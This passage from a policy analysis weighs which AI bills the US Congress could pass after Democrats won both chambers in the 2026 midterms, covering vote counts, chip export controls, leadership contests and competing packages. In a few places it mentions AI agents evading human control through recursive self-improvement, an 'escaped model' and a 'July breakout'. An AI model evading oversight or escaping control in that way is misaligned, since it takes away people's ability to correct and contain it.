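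The floor also strains Trahan's partnership with Jay Obernolte. According to Bullock, Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign a preemption bill. Trahan accepted preemption in June, and Obernolte accepted audits and federal enforcement. Under the November revision, companies would have both federal and state duties, so Republicans who agreed to the federal duties to get rid of the state ones would have little reason to vote for it.

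## What Congress can pass after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, so from January 2027 they will decide which AI bills get a vote, and Trahan will need fewer Republican votes. Democrats will still need a few Republicans to end debate in the Senate, and they do not have enough seats to override a veto by President Trump on their own.

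### Why the September alarm produced no law

Congress had very little time to respond, because the House planned to leave Washington less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and return after the election. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They granted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about whether Congress had to act. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported, and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the six-week break.

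Trump's "hoax" posts made a deal harder in the Senate too. Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats, so a bill that all of them supported still needed 13 Republicans for cloture. Those Republicans would have had to contradict the president a few weeks before an election to support a bill he might veto.

The members who wanted a law also disagreed about which one. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans, but that both parties were divided internally. The FRONTIER Act, the "kill switch" bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill all had sponsors from both parties and competed for attention. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, already a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, founded an Innovators Caucus to start work on another federal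 framework, this time with small businesses involved.

Committee jurisdiction was another obstacle. Two House committees could claim jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Josh Hawley could hold hearings in his own subcommittee, but his testing bill was in Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, and Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the post-election session in which departing members can still vote.

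Johnson's recess was enough to stop a bill in the House. In the Senate, although Majority Leader John Thune was open to guardrails, negotiators could not agree on a text. Even a longer September session might therefore have produced more hearings but no law.

### What the outgoing Congress is still considering

Republicans who want a law, such as Hawley and Cruz, have reason to act before this Congress ends on January 3. After that, Cruz will no longer be able to schedule a markup as chairman. Democrats have reason to wait, because a deal made in December has to satisfy a Republican majority that will be gone within weeks.

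The AI measures closest to passing are the chip measures in the annual defense bill. Lawmakers moved three export controls aimed at China into that bill in July, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott of South Carolina backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

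Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The three measures work at different points in the supply chain:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
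- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defense bill. This year's attempt has gone further, with support from Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsors the first measure, and Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat. Chip controls are easier for Republicans to support than audits because the controls burden China more than American developers, and a senator who thinks the AI danger is a hoax can vote for them.

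The AI Overwatch Act would limit Trump's discretion. His administration now decides case by case whether China may buy the older H200 chip. The Washington Sun reported that on December 3 lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval. But defense bills are hard to veto. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, and that was on the defense bill for 2021. If Congress sends him the bill after about December 22 and then adjourns for good, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress can't override him.

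### The new numbers

Democrats won control of both chambers (Miller (2026), *Democrats win control of Congress in 2026 midterm elections*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that his party "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). The final count is 56, including two allied independents, one of them Bernie Sanders, and Republicans have 44. In the House, Democrats have won 260 seats and Republicans 173, and runoffs will decide two Louisiana seats.

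If every member votes, the hurdles are these:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats and allies | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None; 42 to 44 Democrats can defect |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None; 5 Democrats can defect |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 of about 174 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

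Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate than in the House, because Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans but only about a sixth of House Republicans. Cloture takes 60 votes however many senators are present, while an override takes two thirds of those voting, so 64 votes would be enough if four senators were absent.

A bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who opposes it. If five Democrats from states with large technology industries opposed a bill, it would need nine Republican votes for cloture and 16 to override a veto.

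Some of the Republicans who might have voted with Democrats are leaving. Thom Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax", is retiring. Three others lost their seats: Susan Collins of Maine, one of the party's best-known moderates; Roger Marshall, who had supported local data center moratoriums; and Jon Husted, whose electricity legislation Trump said he would have signed. Democrats won all four seats, which brings them closer to 60 votes, but most of the remaining Republicans come from states where a primary challenger is a bigger threat to a senator than a Democrat is.

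Democrats could lower the cloture threshold without Republican votes, since a simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. They could also pass a tax on AI companies without cloture by putting it in a budget reconciliation bill. Trump could still veto a bill passed either way, and until January 2029 overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate.

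### Schumer, Van Hollen and the committee dispute

AI became an issue in the Democrats' contest for Senate majority leader. On November 12, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced a challenge to Chuck Schumer of New York, who has led the Senate Democrats since 2017 and wants to continue. A week later, Van Hollen said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He called for mandatory safeguards, liability for harm, and new procedures to prevent powerful companies from stalling a bill indefinitely, according to Popli's *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (2026).

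In his letter to both men, Hickenlooper asked for a "day-one plan". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and support for competition and open-source AI. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, in his reply, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. Van Hollen would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of expert advisers that Congress stopped funding in 1995.

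A spokesperson for Schumer said he had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. Schumer has more of a record on AI than Van Hollen, but it is mixed. In 2023 he organized a series of AI Insight Forums, mostly behind closed doors, and in 2024 he published a list of priorities based on them, but no general AI safety law followed.

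A leader needs 29 of the 56 votes in the caucus. In the public tally Giella cited on November 23, 16 senators supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen. Three more opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 had not taken a clear position. Senators vote by secret ballot, so a public count is a poor basis for a forecast. Van Hollen's supporters include both Sanders and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a moderate, so the contest isn't simply between the left and the center.

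The choice of leader would affect how soon an AI bill gets a vote, and perhaps whether a bill that overrides state laws gets one. It would do little to win over the four Republicans needed.

#### A new committee

Senators also disagree about who should write the bill. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Hickenlooper took up the idea in his letter, and Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers instead. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the "kill switch" bill, had privately suggested a select committee to House Democratic leaders. By late November, Senate Democrats were debating the quickest way to establish guardrails, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

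The argument for a new committee is that AI touches the work of every existing one. In September the Senate's AI bills were spread across committees whose leaders had their own priorities, and nobody was responsible for combining them. A select committee could also build expertise and keep public attention on AI.

Cruz has a reason to object, since a select committee would compete with the Commerce Committee, which he chairs until January and which has the main Senate safety bills. Some Democrats have the same reason. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to succeed him, and a new panel could take over part of the chair's job when she starts.

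Much depends on whether the committee could send bills to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence has that power. Its Special Committee on Aging can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the floor, and a panel like it would leave the Commerce Committee in control of the text. A committee with the power could speed a bill up, but only after the Senate had settled a fight over jurisdiction, hired staff and chosen members. Democrats who want a law in early 2027 would probably get one sooner by starting with an existing bill.

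### Four packages and their votes

#### A ban or a pause

The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence has the fewest likely votes. Casar's Congressional Progressive Caucus had about 100 House members in 2025, fewer than half of the 218 needed, and not all of them support a ban. In the Senate, Abdul El-Sayed is a likely ally for Sanders. Hawley shares Sanders's interest in a data center moratorium, but he has not endorsed the pause, and he dislikes permanent federal agencies of the kind Sanders wants to create. Many Democrats would vote against the ban, particularly those who want American companies to stay ahead of China.

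Trump wrote in September that AI "will not be stopped" during his term. A ban would therefore need 67 votes in the Senate to override his veto. It would be surprising if it got half that many, so it will almost certainly not become law before 2029.

The narrower ban that Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have in mind has better prospects among Democrats. It would still face a veto, and its sponsors would have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. A ban on AI that redesigns itself without human involvement might change little today, while a ban on using AI to write the next model's code would disrupt much of the leading companies' work.

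#### Audits with a federal floor

Trahan's November revision, which lets states set stricter rules, could pass the new House without any Republican votes, even if more than 40 Democrats opposed it. Public Citizen and other progressive groups have asked for binding standards and independent audits, so the left has reason to accept the bill as a first step even if it wants a ban.

Passage in the Senate is less certain. Hawley is the most likely Republican supporter, since he wants mandatory testing and opposed the federal override of state laws in 2025. The other three Republican supporters are hard to identify. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, but voting to keep state laws does not commit a senator to adding federal auditors. Senators who would accept federal rules in exchange for a single national standard would probably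 oppose this package because it doesn't include one.

Trump has not promised to sign such a bill, which would conflict with his March framework and limit his power to restrict a model. The most likely outcome is that the House passes an audit bill with a federal floor, but it then fails in the Senate or is vetoed.

An audit requirement may have its best chance of passing if it is attached to a bill Trump wants. Democrats will control the defense bill in 2027 and could add audits to it, though that may fail, as the Republican attempt to add preemption did in 2025.

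#### Audits with preemption

Adding preemption makes an audit bill more attractive to Trump, although even the July text of the FRONTIER Act preempts less than he wants. He has not publicly committed to signing it.

This package needs a different coalition. If all 44 Republican senators supported it, it would need 16 Democrats for cloture. In the House, about 174 Republicans would need roughly 44 Democrats for a majority. But Hawley and other defenders of state laws would probably defect, and each defection would require another Democratic vote. Cantwell has said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard was too weak, which suggests that a strong enough standard might win her over.

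The larger obstacle is that a majority leader controls the schedule and rarely brings up a bill that most of his party opposes. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but Democrats who signed would be defying their new leaders to override laws in California, New York and Illinois, which together elect 82 House Democrats.

A temporary override, like the three-year limit in the June draft, could make this trade easier for both sides. The trade is likely the only broad safety package that Trump has much reason to sign, but it will probably not reach him unless Republicans offer Democrats stricter federal rules than they have so far.

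#### Children and electricity bills

The narrow bills start with more agreement. The GUARD Act, on AI companions for minors, has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously. There is also a precedent in the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Cruz and Klobuchar, who could not agree on a safety bill in September, had written the act together, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

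Most Democrats and many Republicans would probably vote for a child-safety bill. The likely opponents are civil libertarians in both parties who object to age checks, and members close to the technology industry. Trump has not promised to sign the GUARD Act, but his December 2025 order exempted child-safety laws from its recommendation to override state AI laws.

Trump has gone further on electricity by supporting Husted's bill, which Senate Democrats blocked. In the new Congress they can write their own version, but they risk losing the Republicans and the president if they add conditions on wages or pollution. A bill limited to power costs could win Hawley's vote and perhaps many others from states with angry ratepayers.

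At least one narrow bill of this kind is more likely than not to become law by the end of 2028. It would do nothing about an escaped model. It might even make safety advocates' own bills harder to pass, because a legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI.

### Does the veto favor a light bill?

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He thinks this divided government leaves room for a law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

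Overriding a veto would take the votes of 11 Republican senators, so sponsors who want a law before 2029 will usually have to write one that Trump can accept.

But the argument holds only if Democrats would rather have a light law than none. Some would not, because a weak federal law could override state laws or make Congress feel that it had finished the job. They may also hope to elect a president in 2028 who would sign a stronger bill. Hickenlooper described the next two years as an "audition" before that election, and Democrats could show voters what they support by passing a popular bill even if Trump vetoes it.

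Deadlock is a problem for the administration too, because states can keep passing laws while Congress argues. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, forecasts that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Each strict new state law makes a federal standard more valuable to Trump and AI companies, which gives Democrats a reason to demand more in return for one. If states do little, the light-touch bill that Cato wants becomes more likely over time.

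Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call AI executives to testify, subpoena documents and demand the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models. Hearings could reveal whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the White House Accord, but they cannot stop the release of a dangerous model.

Investors seemed to expect some change. Smith notes that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. The drop is weak evidence about the prospects for safety legislation, since shareholders may have been more worried about taxes, antitrust cases or limits on data centers.

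### Do populists widen the choice or block the deal?

On a hopeful reading, the populists' large demands have made smaller ones look reasonable. Audits that seemed intrusive when the alternative was no regulation now seem moderate next to a ban with 20-year prison terms. The FRONTIER Act became stricter between July and November, and OpenAI began asking for a federal law. Hickenlooper, a former businessman and one of the more moderate Democrats, now raises the possibility of a ban on recursive self-improvement.

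Something similar happened in 1935, when Senator Huey Long of Louisiana was campaigning to confiscate large fortunes. Congress never passed his plan, but historians often partly credit his movement for President Franklin Roosevelt's decision to raise taxes on the rich that year.

In the pessimistic case, critics on each side will reject any compromise. Sanders's supporters may call an audit law a gift to the AI companies, and conservatives may call it a step toward licensing. If enough members of Congress vote no, the companies' voluntary commitments and the state laws will stay in place.

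The history of health insurance supports this reading. In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Wilbur Mills offered a compromise close to President Nixon's plan for national coverage. Labor unions opposed it, partly because they expected the midterms that autumn to produce a Congress strong enough to pass something better. Democrats won heavily, but Congress still passed no national plan.

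The evidence from 2026 fits the hopeful reading better on what Democrats propose, but the pessimistic one better on what becomes law. Populist pressure has strengthened the bills, but so have Coxon, the July breakout and the companies' own appeals, and nobody can separate their effects cleanly. Populist pressure has moved Trump less. He accepted voluntary commitments and a timetable for auditors, and he may go no further unless voters or another serious incident push him.

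What Congress can pass will depend largely on how the populists vote when their preferred bills fail. The 56 Senate votes include Sanders's. If he and two other senators rejected an audit bill as too weak, its sponsors would need seven Republicans for cloture instead of four. If they added preemption to attract those Republicans, they would probably lose Hawley and more of the Democrats.
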